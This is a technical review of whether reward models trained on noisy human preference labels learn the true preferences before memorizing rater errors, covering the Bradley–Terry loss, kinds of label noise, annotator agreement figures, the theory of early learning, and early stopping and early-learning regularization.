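# Early learning as a denoiser: do reward models trained on noisy preferences learn true preferences before rater errors?

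## What does a reward model learn from, and what errors do its labels contain?

A reward model is a neural network that reads a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number. It is trained to give higher numbers to answers people prefer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a stage of training for AI assistants, a language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure shifts the language model towards answers that scored well. People don't read most of these answers, so if the reward model has learned a mistake from human raters, training can reward that mistake repeatedly.

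Raters make mistakes. Research on other neural networks, mainly image classifiers, suggests a possible remedy. Networks trained on partly wrong labels tend to learn the patterns most labels share (early learning) before they fit individual wrong labels in ways that don't generalize (memorization). Stopping training early, or keeping the network close to its early predictions, can therefore filter out noise without any clean labels. Whether this works for reward models depends a good deal on the kinds of errors in their labels.

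### From two answers to a score

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic collected HH-RLHF, a dataset still in heavy use. Crowdworkers chatted with a language model, saw two possible replies at each turn, and picked the more helpful and honest one. In a separate task, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful reply. The interface also recorded how strong each preference was. The team dropped the weakest preferences and treated the rest as binary choices of equal weight, so the network is trained on a fairly hesitant choice in the same way as on an emphatic one. Each resulting preference pair consists of two answers to one prompt and a label saying which one the rater chose.

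Other datasets were built differently. For *HelpSteer2*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) had at least three annotators rate every answer from 0 to 4 on helpfulness and four other attributes. The Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP) consists of pairs of Reddit responses (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024, *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*), presumably written by humans.

To build the reward model, developers usually take a language model and put one extra layer on top, which outputs a score instead of the next word. The network scores both answers of a pair. The chosen answer's score minus the rejected answer's score is the margin, m. The Bradley–Terry model, an old statistical model of paired comparisons, turns the margin into a probability that the chosen answer wins, and the training loss is the negative logarithm of that probability:

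P(chosen wins) = σ(m) = 1 / (1 + e^(−m))

loss = −log σ(m)

For one pair this gives:

| Margin | Probability that the chosen answer wins | Loss | Pull on the margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.127 | 0.12 |
| −2 | 0.12 | 2.127 | 0.88 |

The last column gives the size of the loss's slope, which is how hard a pair pushes its own margin up in a training step. At the start, margins are near 0 and every pair pushes about equally hard, so the majority determines which way the scores move. Later, the pairs that still have negative margins push hardest, and many of them will be mislabeled. A pair with a margin of −2 pushes more than seven times as hard as one with a margin of 2.

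This loss depends only on the difference between the two scores in a pair. Adding the same amount to both changes nothing, so comparison data hold no information about whether an answer is good in absolute terms. The loss also trains the network to predict what raters choose. Bai and colleagues found that reward models trained only on the helpfulness data were very well calibrated, meaning that the score difference between two answers accurately predicted how often crowdworkers preferred the higher-scoring one. However, a network could be perfectly calibrated to crowdworkers' choices and still reproduce all their biases.

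In the reinforcement learning stage, the language model is trained to maximize the reward score minus a penalty for drifting from the model it started as. The penalty is used partly because the scores are reliable only for answers like those in the training data. Bai and colleagues report significant failures when optimization pushed towards much higher scores.

### Four different things called noise

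Some labels are reversed by accident, because the rater was tired, misread something or pressed the wrong button. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) includes a pair from HH-RLHF that looks like an example. The prompt asks how to study efficiently for a test. One answer says only "That's a tough one", while the other suggests breaking the material into parts, reviewing it daily and staying well rested. The label favours the first. We can't know what the rater was thinking, but it is hard to find a taste or principle that would explain the choice. The team trained ten reward models on the dataset, and their average margin on this pair was −5.86, meaning that on average they scored the rejected answer higher.

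Labels on near-ties are close to random, but it is hard to call them errors. In a second pair from the same paper, somebody wants help with an outdoor running routine. One reply asks what kind of running they are interested in, and the other asks what kind of program they are looking for. The average margin was 0.0027. Whichever reply the rater picks still enters the training set as the clear winner.

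A good part of what looks like disagreement between people may come from individuals judging inconsistently. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how assistants should use what they remember about a user, had ten participants repeat their judgements after three days with their earlier choices hidden. They preferred the same answer in 68.0% of 75 comparisons, though with so few comparisons the figure could easily be off by ten points in either direction. Choices of "slightly better" were so inconsistent that the study tested its models only on the "much better" ones.

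Raters can also disagree without either making an error. Suppose a user asks why the sky is blue, and one answer is two sentences long while the other spends a page explaining the scattering of light. One rater prefers the long answer and another prefers the short one, and both report their preferences correctly. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses this sort of case to argue that some tasks have no single correct preference. If each pair gets only one label, the dataset records only the preference of whichever rater happened to label it.

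*Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that small reward-model margins did not help identify the pairs on which annotators diverged. It tested Bradley–Terry reward models on two datasets with several annotators per pair. The models scored between 0.44 and 0.49 on a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

Labels can also contain systematic errors, which recur whenever some recognizable feature is present. Bai and colleagues did not expect their crowdworkers to do much fact-checking, and the crowdworkers often preferred replies containing web links that did not work. If a user asks for a source, for example, rater after rater might prefer an answer that links to a nonexistent page over one that admits it has no link. Asking more raters does not correct this error, because they share it.

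*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) explains that errors tied to the rater's condition at the time can all push labels in one direction, concentrate in certain types of prompt, and recur across raters who work under similar conditions. These errors add up over many pairs, while scattered slips largely cancel. In the paper's example, a small shift in the chance of preferring an answer, from 0.50 to 0.53, changes the margin by about 0.12 under the Bradley–Terry model. The paper concludes from this algebra and from evidence in other supervised learning that reward models are likely to learn such shifts.

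Of the four kinds of error, researchers imitate slips when they add random error, meaning wrong labels that are equally likely whatever the pair contains. Shen and colleagues do this in the standard way, by swapping the chosen and rejected answers with a fixed probability. Near-ties are only partly random in this sense, because the direction of the label is random but which pairs are near-ties depends on their content.

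### What "true preference" can mean without an answer key

Calling a label wrong assumes that there is a right one. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) formalizes this assumption. It defines each answer's true value as coming from a clean distribution that nobody observes, and the answer's noise rate as the probability that the recorded value differs from the true one. The paper's experiments treat a dataset's own labels as correct, flip a known share of them, and measure how well a model trained on the result predicts untouched labels. This method is good enough for studying slips but can't be used to study systematic error, because any mistakes the original raters shared are counted as correct.

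A deeper worry is that raters may have no stable preferences to recover. Psychologists have long studied choice blindness, in which people accept an option they did not pick as if they had chosen it. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) tested this in preference labelling and found that annotators did not detect swapped preferences. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) adds that inconsistencies in ratings vary systematically with the framing of the prompt and the type of content, so random error and bored annotators cannot explain all of them. Richer statistical models, such as those with separate parameters for each annotator, could capture these patterns. The paper acknowledges that such models exist but denies that they settle the matter. That seems right, because a model of how a rater's answers vary does not show which answers to believe.

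*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) sorts the cases before training. It filters out labels that contradict the recorded order of the pair and calls these annotation errors. It reserves "disagreement" for cases where annotators keep the same winner but grade the answers differently, such as good and normal versus good and bad. This distinction is clear and a program can apply it, but it has no category for the two raters with opposite views on the blue sky.

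A workable definition has to be looser, so this report defines the true preference on a pair as the answer that most of the people the reward model is meant to represent would choose if they read both answers carefully and checked the relevant facts. If they would split about evenly, the pair has no true preference and neither label is an error. Experiments can only approximate this hypothetical choice, using the labels from before any were flipped, expert labels, or a stronger judge. By this definition, preferring the answer with the dead link is an error, because few people who had clicked the link would still choose that answer.

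### How noisy are the data?

The most commonly cited figure for annotator agreement is 60 to 70%. *Two Minds Better Than One* (Zhang, Jing and colleagues, 2025) attributes it to Anthropic and NVIDIA, but neither original paper fully supports it. Bai and colleagues report about 63%, but that is how often Anthropic's researchers agreed with crowdworkers, not how often crowdworkers agreed with one another.

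Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA report a weighted Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance and penalizes large differences in rating more than small ones. For helpfulness, kappa was 0.465 in the initial collection, 0.706 after they clarified the guidelines and removed unreliable annotators, and 0.791 after a final filter. A kappa of 0.706 does not mean that annotators agreed 70% of the time. It is also partly due to selection, since the team kept only the three annotations most in agreement for each sample and in the end left out about half of all annotations.

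The range itself is roughly right. *Safe RLHF* (2023) measured percentage agreement among crowdworkers at 69.00% when they judged helpfulness alone, 66.53% when they judged safety alone, and 61.65% when they had to give one overall preference. Wang and colleagues at Fudan University cite 72.6% for OpenAI's labellers.

The rate at which raters disagree differs from the rate at which each one makes errors. If two raters each get a pair wrong with probability e, independently, they agree with probability (1 − e)² + e². Agreement of 60 to 70% then corresponds to an error rate of roughly 18 to 28%, well below the disagreement rate of 30 to 40%. This calculation assumes that raters disagree only by mistake, so it overestimates the error rate when their tastes differ. It underestimates the error rate when raters make the same mistake, such as missing the dead link, because they then agree.

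Pan and colleagues took a different approach in a 2026 paper that mainly proposes a training method called SelectiveRM. They ran Cleanlab, an open-source library that compares each label with a trained classifier's prediction and flags the label when the two disagree strongly enough.

| Dataset | Source of labels | Samples | Flagged as possibly wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Humans and AI | 118,251 | 1.44% |
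| HelpSteer | Humans | 28,264 | 3.58% |
| UltraFeedback | AI | 97,816 | 6.09% |
| HH-RLHF | Humans | 321,600 | 38.97% |
| SHP | Humans | 355,456 | 47.77% |

HH-RLHF's label error rate may not really be eleven times HelpSteer's. The paper treats a sample as one prompt with one answer, and its 321,600 HH-RLHF samples are nearly twice the roughly 162,000 comparisons that Bai and colleagues collected. This suggests that each answer was entered separately, labeled as a winner or a loser. But a weak answer can beat a worse one, and a good answer can lose to a better one, so a classifier that sees one answer at a time will disagree with many of these labels even if the raters made no mistakes. HelpSteer, UltraFeedback and PKU-SafeRLHF avoid this problem because they include ratings of individual answers. HH-RLHF's reported rate of 47.77% is also close to the 50% that a classifier would get wrong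 by guessing.

The average margin across the ten reward models from Fudan was negative for about 25% of the HH-RLHF training pairs. GPT-4 then relabeled pairs from separate validation data. It agreed with the original label on 16.4% of the 500 pairs with the lowest margins, 54.4% of those with margins near zero and 95.6% of the 500 with the highest. Many of the pairs with the lowest margins therefore seem to be mislabeled, to the extent that GPT-4 is a reliable judge.

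But both methods can miss consistent rater errors, because the model that flags suspect labels was trained on those same labels. Suppose that in 100 pairs one answer contains a dead link, and raters prefer it in 80 of them. A model trained on these data may well learn to give links high scores. It will then assign positive margins to the 80 wrong labels and flag the 20 correct ones. The estimated error rate will be 20% when the true rate is 80%, and correcting the flagged labels will make the data worse. A low estimate can therefore mean either that the labels are clean or that the mistakes are consistent. Pan and colleagues treat the labels in three of their datasets as reliable because the estimates are low, but that reasoning holds at most for occasional slips. They concede that their own method may struggle when noise resembles a systematic pattern in clean data.

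Two questions remain. The first is whether, when label errors are random, a reward model learns the preference that most pairs share before it memorizes the individual errors, so that stopping training early enough keeps it from learning them. The second is whether the model still learns the true preference first when raters make the same error every time a response contains a link or some other recognizable feature. Many pairs then share the error, so a network can learn it without memorizing individual pairs.

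## Do neural networks learn the correct labels before they memorize the wrong ones, and why?

When label errors are random, neural networks mostly learn the correct labels before they memorize the wrong ones. Researchers have seen this order many times in image classifiers. A short calculation explains it and applies almost unchanged to preference pairs. The exceptions help show what this order depends on.

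### The first experiments

Large networks have more parameters than training examples, so in principle they could store every label separately. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) tested whether ordinary training would lead them to do this. The experiment replaced all the training labels in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with random ones. A small version of Inception, an image network, still matched 100% of its training labels, but it scored 9.78% on new images, about what guessing would give. On ImageNet, with roughly a million photographs in 1,000 classes, a network fitted 95.20% of the random labels, even with training settings meant for real ones.

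The team also tried corrupting only some of the labels. The networks again fitted every training set perfectly, but their accuracy on new images declined gradually as the share of random labels grew, so they must have picked up whatever real signal was left. These results all describe networks at the end of training. They show that a network trained for long enough will fit wrong labels, but not whether it fits the correct ones first.

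In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) studied the beginning of training instead. They reasoned that if networks stored examples one by one, no example should be much harder than another. To test this, they trained a small network for one epoch (one pass through the training set) from each of 100 random starting points, and counted how often it got each of 1,000 examples wrong. With real data, the network got many examples right nearly every time and others wrong nearly every time. When they replaced the images with random noise, the error counts varied between examples only about as much as they would by chance. Arpit and colleagues conjecture that the easy examples follow simple patterns, which the network reliably learns in its first epoch.

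This evidence is indirect, because the correct and wrong labels never competed within one training set. But they also found that enlarging the training set lengthened training much more when the data contained noise, which fits the same explanation. A network can learn most of what an extra handwritten 7 shows from the other 7s, but it has to memorize each extra random example.

Liu, Razavian and colleagues (2020) observed this directly in *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels*. They flipped 40% of the CIFAR-10 labels at random and trained a 34-layer image network. Throughout training, they recorded whether the network predicted each mislabeled image's true class, its wrong label, or some third class. Early on, the network predicted the true class for many of these images, but later it switched to the wrong labels. For example, it might first classify a photograph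 of a cat as a cat and later as a truck, even though the photograph was labeled "truck" from the start.

### How much noise can early learning withstand?

Baygorrea and Gomes (2026) give more precise figures in *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks*. They trained a fairly small network on MNIST, which has 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images of handwritten digits. They gave a fixed share of the training images a wrong label, chosen uniformly at random from the nine incorrect digits, and averaged the results over ten runs at each noise level.

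| Labels made wrong | Mislabeled images predicted as their true digit, epoch 5 | Best test accuracy | Test accuracy, epoch 200 | Mislabeled images predicted as their wrong label, epoch 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 96.3% | 97.3% | 85.5% | 97.9% |
| 40% | 95.7% | 96.5% | 65.9% | 98.0% |
| 60% | 93.8% | 94.8% | 43.0% | 97.4% |
| 80% | 82.8% | 86.3% | 20.0% | 96.2% |

At epoch 5 the network had memorized at most 3% of the wrong labels. Memorization picked up around epochs 10 to 12 and reached its halfway point around epochs 18 to 23. Test accuracy peaked between epochs 3 and 6 and fell as memorization advanced. For several epochs, then, the network had learned most of what was useful and hardly any of the errors. The experiment used a small network and an easy dataset with artificial noise, and Baygorrea and Gomes limit their conclusions accordingly.

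In the last row of the table, four labels in five were wrong, yet the network classified 82.8% of the mislabeled images correctly. It could do so because the errors were spread across all the other digits. Among images of a 7, for example, 20% still had the label 7, while each of the nine wrong labels appeared on only about 9%, so the correct label was still the most common one.

A preference pair has only one wrong label, so errors can't spread across many classes as they can in image datasets. If 40% of MNIST labels are wrong and the errors are spread evenly over the other nine digits, the correct label outnumbers each wrong one by 60 to about 4. In a preference dataset with the same error rate, the ratio is 60 to 40, and at 50% the labels carry no information about the true preference. The high noise levels in image experiments are therefore a poor guide to how much noise a reward model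 can tolerate.

Baygorrea and Gomes also tried making every label wrong. Test accuracy then dropped to 0.5%, far below the 10% expected from guessing. The network had evidently learned that images of a given digit were never labeled as that digit, and so avoided the correct answer. A network learns early whatever regularity the labels contain, whether or not it reflects the truth.

### Does the order hold outside image classification?

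In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) found the same two phases in small language models learning arithmetic. They trained a four-layer model from scratch on 40,000 sums of two four-digit numbers, and gave 5% of the sums a random wrong answer in which every digit differed from the correct one. For example, 3012 + 2473 might have the answer 7143 instead of 5485.

The model never saw the correct answers to these sums, but by step 4,000 it got the first digit right for nearly all of them. This accuracy started to fall only after step 5,000, when the number of memorized answers started to rise. A second task, with questions such as "Who is the crush of Adam's mentor?", gave a similar result. These models are tiny compared with the ones that developers turn into reward models, but both are transformers, so the order isn't peculiar to image networks.

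Du and colleagues don't claim that generalization always comes first. The best-known counterexample is grokking, in which a network fits its whole training set and learns the underlying rule only much later. In *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, Liu and Lu (2026) added wrong labels to a task of this kind, in which networks add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113 (so 100 + 50 gives 37). Accuracy rose earlier on the wrong labels than on the correct ones, although the difference in speed was not drastic.

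Early learning offers no protection here because the network finds the rule late, so at the start it has to memorize the correct answers in much the same way as the wrong ones. Liu and Lu also point to their training method, which uses the entire training set for every update. They calculate that each wrong label can then influence an update more than each correct one. Most networks instead train on small batches, each with different wrong labels, and Liu and Lu expect the effect to weaken or disappear there.

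They also report that wrong labels came first on MNIST, but that evidence is weak because chance alone would produce nearly the same figures. With 5% of labels wrong, their network matched 10.87% of the wrong labels after one epoch and only 2.86% of the correct ones. When a network gives the wrong digit, it has a one in nine chance of matching a randomly chosen wrong label, so a network that is wrong on about 97% of images would match about 10.8% of the wrong labels by chance. After the second epoch, it was right on 46.29% of the correctly labeled images, so chance would give about 6.0% on the wrong labels, and the reported figure is 6.47%. These estimates assume that the wrong labels were spread evenly over the nine incorrect digits, as they were in the arithmetic task. The network may therefore have memorized almost nothing in those two epochs.

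The arithmetic result still holds, and it suggests that networks learn the shared pattern first only when it is easier to find than the individual labels are to memorize. Reward models probably meet this condition more easily than a network learning modular addition from scratch. They start as language models already trained on a great deal of text, so features such as whether an answer is relevant to the question are presumably available from the beginning.

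### Why the shared pattern usually comes first

The two phases can occur without a deep network. Liu and colleagues prove that they occur in a linear classifier, which multiplies each feature of an input by a weight and adds up the results.

Their setting has two clouds of points in p-dimensional space. One cloud is centred on a vector v of length 1, the other on −v, and the points scatter around their centre equally in every direction, with standard deviation σ. The classifier has to tell which cloud a point came from. Only the point's position along v helps, because in all other directions the points differ only at random.

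Liu and colleagues add noise by replacing each label, with probability Δ, by the result of a coin toss. Half the tosses give the correct label anyway, so the share of wrong labels is Δ/2, which can be anything below 50%.

In each training step, every example pushes the weights towards fitting its own label. At the start, all examples push about equally hard, as preference pairs do under the Bradley–Terry loss. The correctly labeled examples push in the direction of v and outnumber the mislabeled ones, which push against it. The random parts of the examples point in different directions and largely cancel out. The weights therefore move towards v, and the classifier gets better at predicting the true labels, even for the mislabeled points.

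Once the classifier gets the correctly labeled points right, they contribute less to the gradient, while the mislabeled points contribute more. The weights then move more slowly along v and begin to move in directions perpendicular to it. Each point has its own random position in those directions, so the classifier can use them to fit one point's label with little effect on its predictions for the others. With enough dimensions, it can eventually fit all the wrong labels.

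The proof requires random errors and a scatter σ below a threshold that depends on the noise level, and it applies in the limit of very many examples and dimensions. The number of dimensions p must also be between 1 − Δ/2 and 1 times the number of examples. With 30% of labels wrong, that means between 70 and 100 dimensions for every 100 examples.

Under these conditions, with probability approaching 1, there is a time T before which training moves the weights well in the direction of v. At time T, the classifier is more accurate on the mislabeled points than it was at the start. If training continues forever, the classifier memorizes every wrong label.

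The theorem guarantees that the classifier at time T is better than an untrained one, but not that it is close to perfect. It also gives no way of recognizing T when you can't see the true labels. The argument extends to deep networks only by analogy. Liu and colleagues show that a wrong label enters the training gradient of a deep network in the same form as in the linear case, which makes the same behaviour plausible but doesn't prove it.

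### The same calculation for preference pairs

The linear case is very close to a reward model's final layer, which also computes a weighted sum of features. Suppose the truly better answer in every pair has one more unit of some feature, such as addressing the question, and the model gives that feature weight w. If the model has learned nothing else, it scores the better answer higher by w. Suppose also that a random share ε of the labels is flipped.

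In a correctly labeled pair the margin is w, and the Bradley–Terry loss pulls w upwards with strength σ(−w), where σ now stands for the sigmoid function. In a flipped pair the margin is −w, and the loss pulls w downwards with strength σ(w). The average pull over all pairs is

pull = (1 − ε) · σ(−w) − ε · σ(w) = (1 − ε) − σ(w)

At the start w is 0 and σ(w) is 0.5, so the pull is 0.5 − ε. Without any noise it would be 0.5. The first push along the shared feature is therefore 1 − 2ε times as large as it would be with clean labels. The pull stops when σ(w) reaches 1 − ε, which happens at

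w = log((1 − ε) / ε)

| Share of flipped labels | First push, compared with clean labels | Where the margin settles | Predicted probability that the better answer wins | Average loss at that point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.8 | 2.20 | 0.90 | 0.325 |
| 20% | 0.6 | 1.39 | 0.80 | 0.500 |
| 30% | 0.4 | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.611 |
| 40% | 0.2 | 0.41 | 0.60 | 0.673 |

Random flips slow the model's learning and make it less confident, but they don't reverse its preferences. As long as fewer than half the labels are wrong, the model ends up scoring the better answer higher in every pair, including the pairs whose labels favour the other answer. A model that gives its preferred answer a 0.70 probability of winning in every pair may still be picking the better answer every time, because it has learned that the labels agree with its choice only 70% of the time.

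The net pull is zero at this point because the correct and flipped pairs cancel out. Out of 100 pairs with 30 flips, the 70 correct ones each pull with a strength of 0.3 and the 30 flipped ones each pull the other way with a strength of 0.7, so each side totals 21.

A similar balance appears in two-layer networks, which Kaltampanidis, Pechenizkiy and Pinson analyzed in *On the Learning Dynamics of Label-Noise Memorization in ReLU MLPs* (ICML 2026). In their analysis, label noise at first slows the growth of the first-layer weights but leaves their direction largely unchanged, as the factor 1 − 2ε describes. Their MNIST experiments suggest that the opposing pushes of clean and noisy examples can then balance before memorization begins.

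With 30% of the labels flipped, the shared feature can lower the average loss from its starting value of 0.693 to 0.611, but no further. To get the loss near zero, the model has to use features that distinguish individual pairs, such as an unusual phrase that occurs in only one answer. If that answer's pair has the wrong label, the model can lower the loss by giving the phrase a large positive or negative weight.

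Such a feature could have grown from the start, but very slowly. The loss is an average over all n pairs, so a feature that occurs in only one pair starts with a gradient of size 1/(2n), while the shared feature starts with (1 − 2ε)/2. With 10,000 pairs and 30% of labels flipped, the shared feature initially grows 4,000 times as fast.

A real answer has many peculiarities. If each pair has 100 features of its own, all of the same size, they shift that pair's margin 100 times as fast as one would, and the shared feature's lead shrinks from 4,000 to 40. The small scatter σ in Liu and colleagues' theorem probably serves to limit this effect. In their setting the number of dimensions grows with the number of examples, so with a large scatter the individual features could shift margins as fast as the shared one.

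Once the shared feature has settled, the flipped pairs pull on their own features with a strength of 0.7, compared with 0.3 for the correct pairs, so the flipped pairs' margins change more than twice as fast.

One result in Attri and Guth (2026), *Memorization in image classification*, doesn't fit this simple account. They trained some networks on the true CIFAR-10 labels and others on completely random ones, and counted how many times a network had to see each image before it had fitted 95% of the labels. This number fell as the training set grew, roughly as a + b/n, where n is the number of images. If every arbitrary label had a feature to itself, the number shouldn't depend much on n. The constant b was about 75,000 for both true and random labels, while a was 10.3 for true labels and 34.7 for random ones. Fitting one arbitrary label makes it easier to fit others, and Attri and Guth don't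 know why.

This experiment doesn't test the order directly, because no network in it saw a mixture of correct and wrong labels. But the formula gives a rough idea of the gap. With the full 50,000 images, a network needs about 12 passes for true labels and 36 for random ones, a ratio of 3. With a sixteenth of the images, it needs about 34 and 59, a ratio of 1.7. If mixed labels behave similarly, a larger dataset leaves more room to stop between learning the pattern and memorizing the errors.

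### When does memorizing an error do harm?

Memorization is harmless in the calculation above because a phrase that occurs in one training pair never appears again. The model therefore scores new pairs by the shared feature, whose weight still has the right sign. Real features are seldom confined to one pair, so if the model has memorized a rater's error through the weight on a phrase, that weight will distort the score of any new answer containing the phrase.

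The damage from memorizing wrong labels varies greatly. On MNIST with 40% wrong labels, test accuracy fell from 96.5% to 65.9%. Du and colleagues trained a model on arithmetic data with only 5% wrong sums, and it memorized nearly all of them but still answered nearly all new sums correctly. The lower error rate must explain part of the difference, and Du and colleagues acknowledge that generalization would eventually collapse with more noise.

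They also used a technique called the logit lens to see how the trained model stored the errors. It shows what answer the model would have given if its processing had stopped at an earlier layer. On the mislabeled sums, the third of the four layers gave the correct first digit about 50% of the time and the memorized wrong one about 10% of the time. The last layer gave the memorized digit nearly 100% of the time and the correct one almost never. So the model still did a good part of the addition and then overrode the result in the last layer.

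In the task about people's relationships, the model even relied on the correct reasoning to recall the wrong answers it had memorized. When Du and colleagues removed the traces of the person in the middle of the chain (Adam's mentor, for example), the model became worse at recalling those answers, although in principle it could have stored them without working out who the mentor was.

Larger networks may be better able to fit wrong labels without disrupting the rule they learn from correct ones. Arpit and colleagues found that networks needed more hidden units to do well on MNIST when the training set contained noise. They suggest that the extra capacity lets a network fit the noise without disturbing what it has learned from real data. In Liu and Lu's experiments with modular addition, once a network was large enough to fit all its labels, increasing its size further did not hurt accuracy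 on new sums and generally improved it.

Liu and Lu could recover the rule even after the networks had memorized the wrong labels. The weights of a network that has learned modular addition form wave-like patterns. When Liu and Lu kept only the strongest frequency in each neuron, networks trained with 80% wrong labels reached near-perfect accuracy on new sums. These networks had learned the rule, although the noise had hidden it.

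This filter works because the form of the solution to modular addition is known, and nobody has a comparable description of human preferences. A more general method, which keeps only the neurons that seem most important, helped much less. Memorization in a reward model is therefore probably easier to avoid than to undo.

When memorization affects new inputs, its effects are hard to predict. Attri and Guth trained 20 networks on the same random labels from different starting points. The networks came to agree on the training images, but on new images they grew more confident while disagreeing more with one another. Reward models that have memorized errors might likewise give new answers confident scores that vary from one training run to the next. Comparing several such models on the training pairs would not reveal the problem, because they would all reproduce the same wrong labels.

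### What do the guarantees assume about noise?

In 2019, before Liu and colleagues' proof, Li, Soltanolkotabi and Oymak proved that gradient descent with early stopping is robust to label noise in networks with more parameters than necessary. They treat the problem as least-squares regression, training the network to match numbers, whereas Liu and colleagues treat it as classification.

Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, studied learning from noisy preferences with methods such as direct preference optimization (DPO), which train the language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. In DPO, an answer's implicit reward depends on how much more likely the trained model is to write it than the original model was. The loss is the Bradley–Terry loss applied to the difference between the two answers' implicit rewards,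 so the mathematics is closely related to that of reward model training.

Im and Li assume that each label is flipped independently with probability ε. They also assume that the network's internal representations of the prompts form two clusters on a sphere, and that all prompts in a cluster have the same single-token preferred answer, which differs between the clusters. This setup is much simpler than comparing two full replies to a user's question, but it has the same basic structure as Liu and colleagues' two clouds.

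Their theorem covers only a limited number of training steps, while the loss is still within a constant factor of its starting value. In effect it describes a model that stops early, and it doesn't say what happens once memorization sets in. Within that limit, suppose there are N training pairs and γ measures how tightly the clusters hold together. If the noise rate satisfies

ε ≤ 1/2 − C · ((2 + γ)/γ) · √(log N / N)

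for some constant C, then with high probability the share of new pairs that the model gets wrong is at most

c · exp(−dγ² / (5(2 + γ)))

where d is the number of dimensions of the representation and c is another constant. A lot depends on γ. With 512 dimensions and γ = 1, the exponential is about 10⁻¹⁵, so errors on new pairs practically disappear. With γ = 1/8 it is 0.47, and the theorem promises next to nothing. Tight clusters are not sufficient either, since the theorem also requires them to be far enough apart.

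For less clearly separated data, Im and Li find that the number of pairs needed to withstand a noise rate ε grows at least as fast as 1/(1 − 2ε)², ignoring logarithmic factors. The first-push calculation suggests the same scaling, because flips multiply the signal by 1 − 2ε, while chance fluctuations shrink only with the square root of the number of pairs. The value of 1/(1 − 2ε)² is 6.25 at 30% noise and 25 at 40%. If raters' error rates are between 18 and 28%, as agreement figures of 60 to 70% would imply, a developer would need about 2.4 to 5.2 times as many pairs as with clean labels.

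Im and Li tested the theory on Llama-3.1-8B, a language model from Meta, using statements about particular behaviours. They flipped between 0 and 50% of the labels and trained the model for two epochs. The model stayed accurate at higher noise rates for "willingness to make acausal trades" than for "desire to remove safety precautions". The average representations of the two classes of statement were 18.3 units apart for the first behaviour and 5.1 for the second.

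The network matters as well as the data. An instruction-tuned version of the same model separated the statements further and resisted noise better, while a smaller model with 3 billion parameters did worse at both. This supports the idea that the shared pattern has to be easy to find, and that a capable language model starts out better able to find it.

Im and Li obtain nearly the same guarantee for a second kind of noise besides accidental slips, in which the chance of a wrong label depends on how close the two answers are in true quality. Near-ties get almost random labels, while clear cases get mostly correct ones. With both kinds of noise, the better answer is always more likely to be labeled the winner.

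They expect the result to hold when each pair has its own error rate, with ε as the average, because the proof only needs to control how many labels are wrong. That seems too optimistic when errors cluster around a recognizable feature. Suppose a tenth of all pairs contain a dead link, and raters get 80% of those wrong but only 5% of the rest. The average error rate is only 12.5%, but most labels on the pairs with dead links favour the worse answer.

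## How do early stopping and early-learning regularization remove label noise without clean labels?

Both methods rely on a network's early predictions rather than on labels it has not yet fitted. Early stopping ends training before the network fits those labels. Early-learning regularization (ELR) lets training continue but adds a penalty for departing from the early predictions. Both methods also hinder learning from correct labels that are hard to fit, and someone still has to choose the stopping point or the strength of the penalty.

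### What early stopping keeps and what it loses

Early stopping leaves out correct labels that the network has not learned yet, along with individual errors. A network might learn to recognize ordinary tabby cats within a few epochs and need many more to recognize a hairless one. In a preference dataset, the shorter of two answers might be better because the longer one gives a wrong drug dose. If few other pairs depend on drug doses, the model has to learn this label in much the same way as it would memorize an error, so stopping early prevents both.

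*Early Stopping Against Label Noise Without Validation Data* (Yuan, Feng and Liu, 2025) reports results that show the size of this loss for image networks trained on CIFAR-10 with 40% random label noise. With ordinary training, the best checkpoint (a saved copy of the network) classified 81.8% of the test images correctly. The same type of network reached 90.5% with ELR. Even perfectly timed stopping was therefore almost nine percentage points less accurate than ELR on the same noisy labels.

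*Robust Early-Learning* (2021) reports that wrong labels interfere with the learning of correct ones even before the stopping point. This fits the calculation for preference pairs, in which flipped labels shrink the first update along the shared feature. When Yuan and colleagues made the errors depend on image content, the best checkpoint's accuracy fell from 84.3% at 20% noise to 64.7% at 50%. Early stopping can only select the best network from a run, and with a lot of noise that network may be poor.

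### Can noisy labels show when to stop?

Practitioners usually choose a stopping point by holding out some of the data, measuring accuracy on it after every epoch, and keeping the checkpoint with the highest accuracy. The held-out labels contain the same kinds of errors as the training labels, but this matters less than one might expect if the errors are random.

Suppose a reward model picks the truly better answer in a share a of pairs, and a random share ε of the held-out labels is flipped. The model agrees with a label if it is right and the label is correct, or if it is wrong and the label is flipped:

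measured accuracy = (1 − ε) · a + ε · (1 − a) = ε + (1 − 2ε) · a

With 30% of labels flipped, a model with a true accuracy of 75% scores 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.75 = 60% on the noisy labels, and a model with a true accuracy of 80% scores 62%. Both scores are too low, and the gap between them shrinks from 5 points to 2, but the more accurate model still scores higher. As long as the flip rate ε is below one half, the checkpoint with the highest expected score on noisy labels is also the most accurate one.

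Chen, Ye and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness of Accuracy Metric and its Inspirations in Learning with Noisy Labels*, proved a version of this for any number of classes. They assume that the chance of each wrong label depends only on the example's true class, and that the correct label is the most common one in every class. A perfect classifier then gets the highest possible accuracy on noisy labels, 1 − ε.

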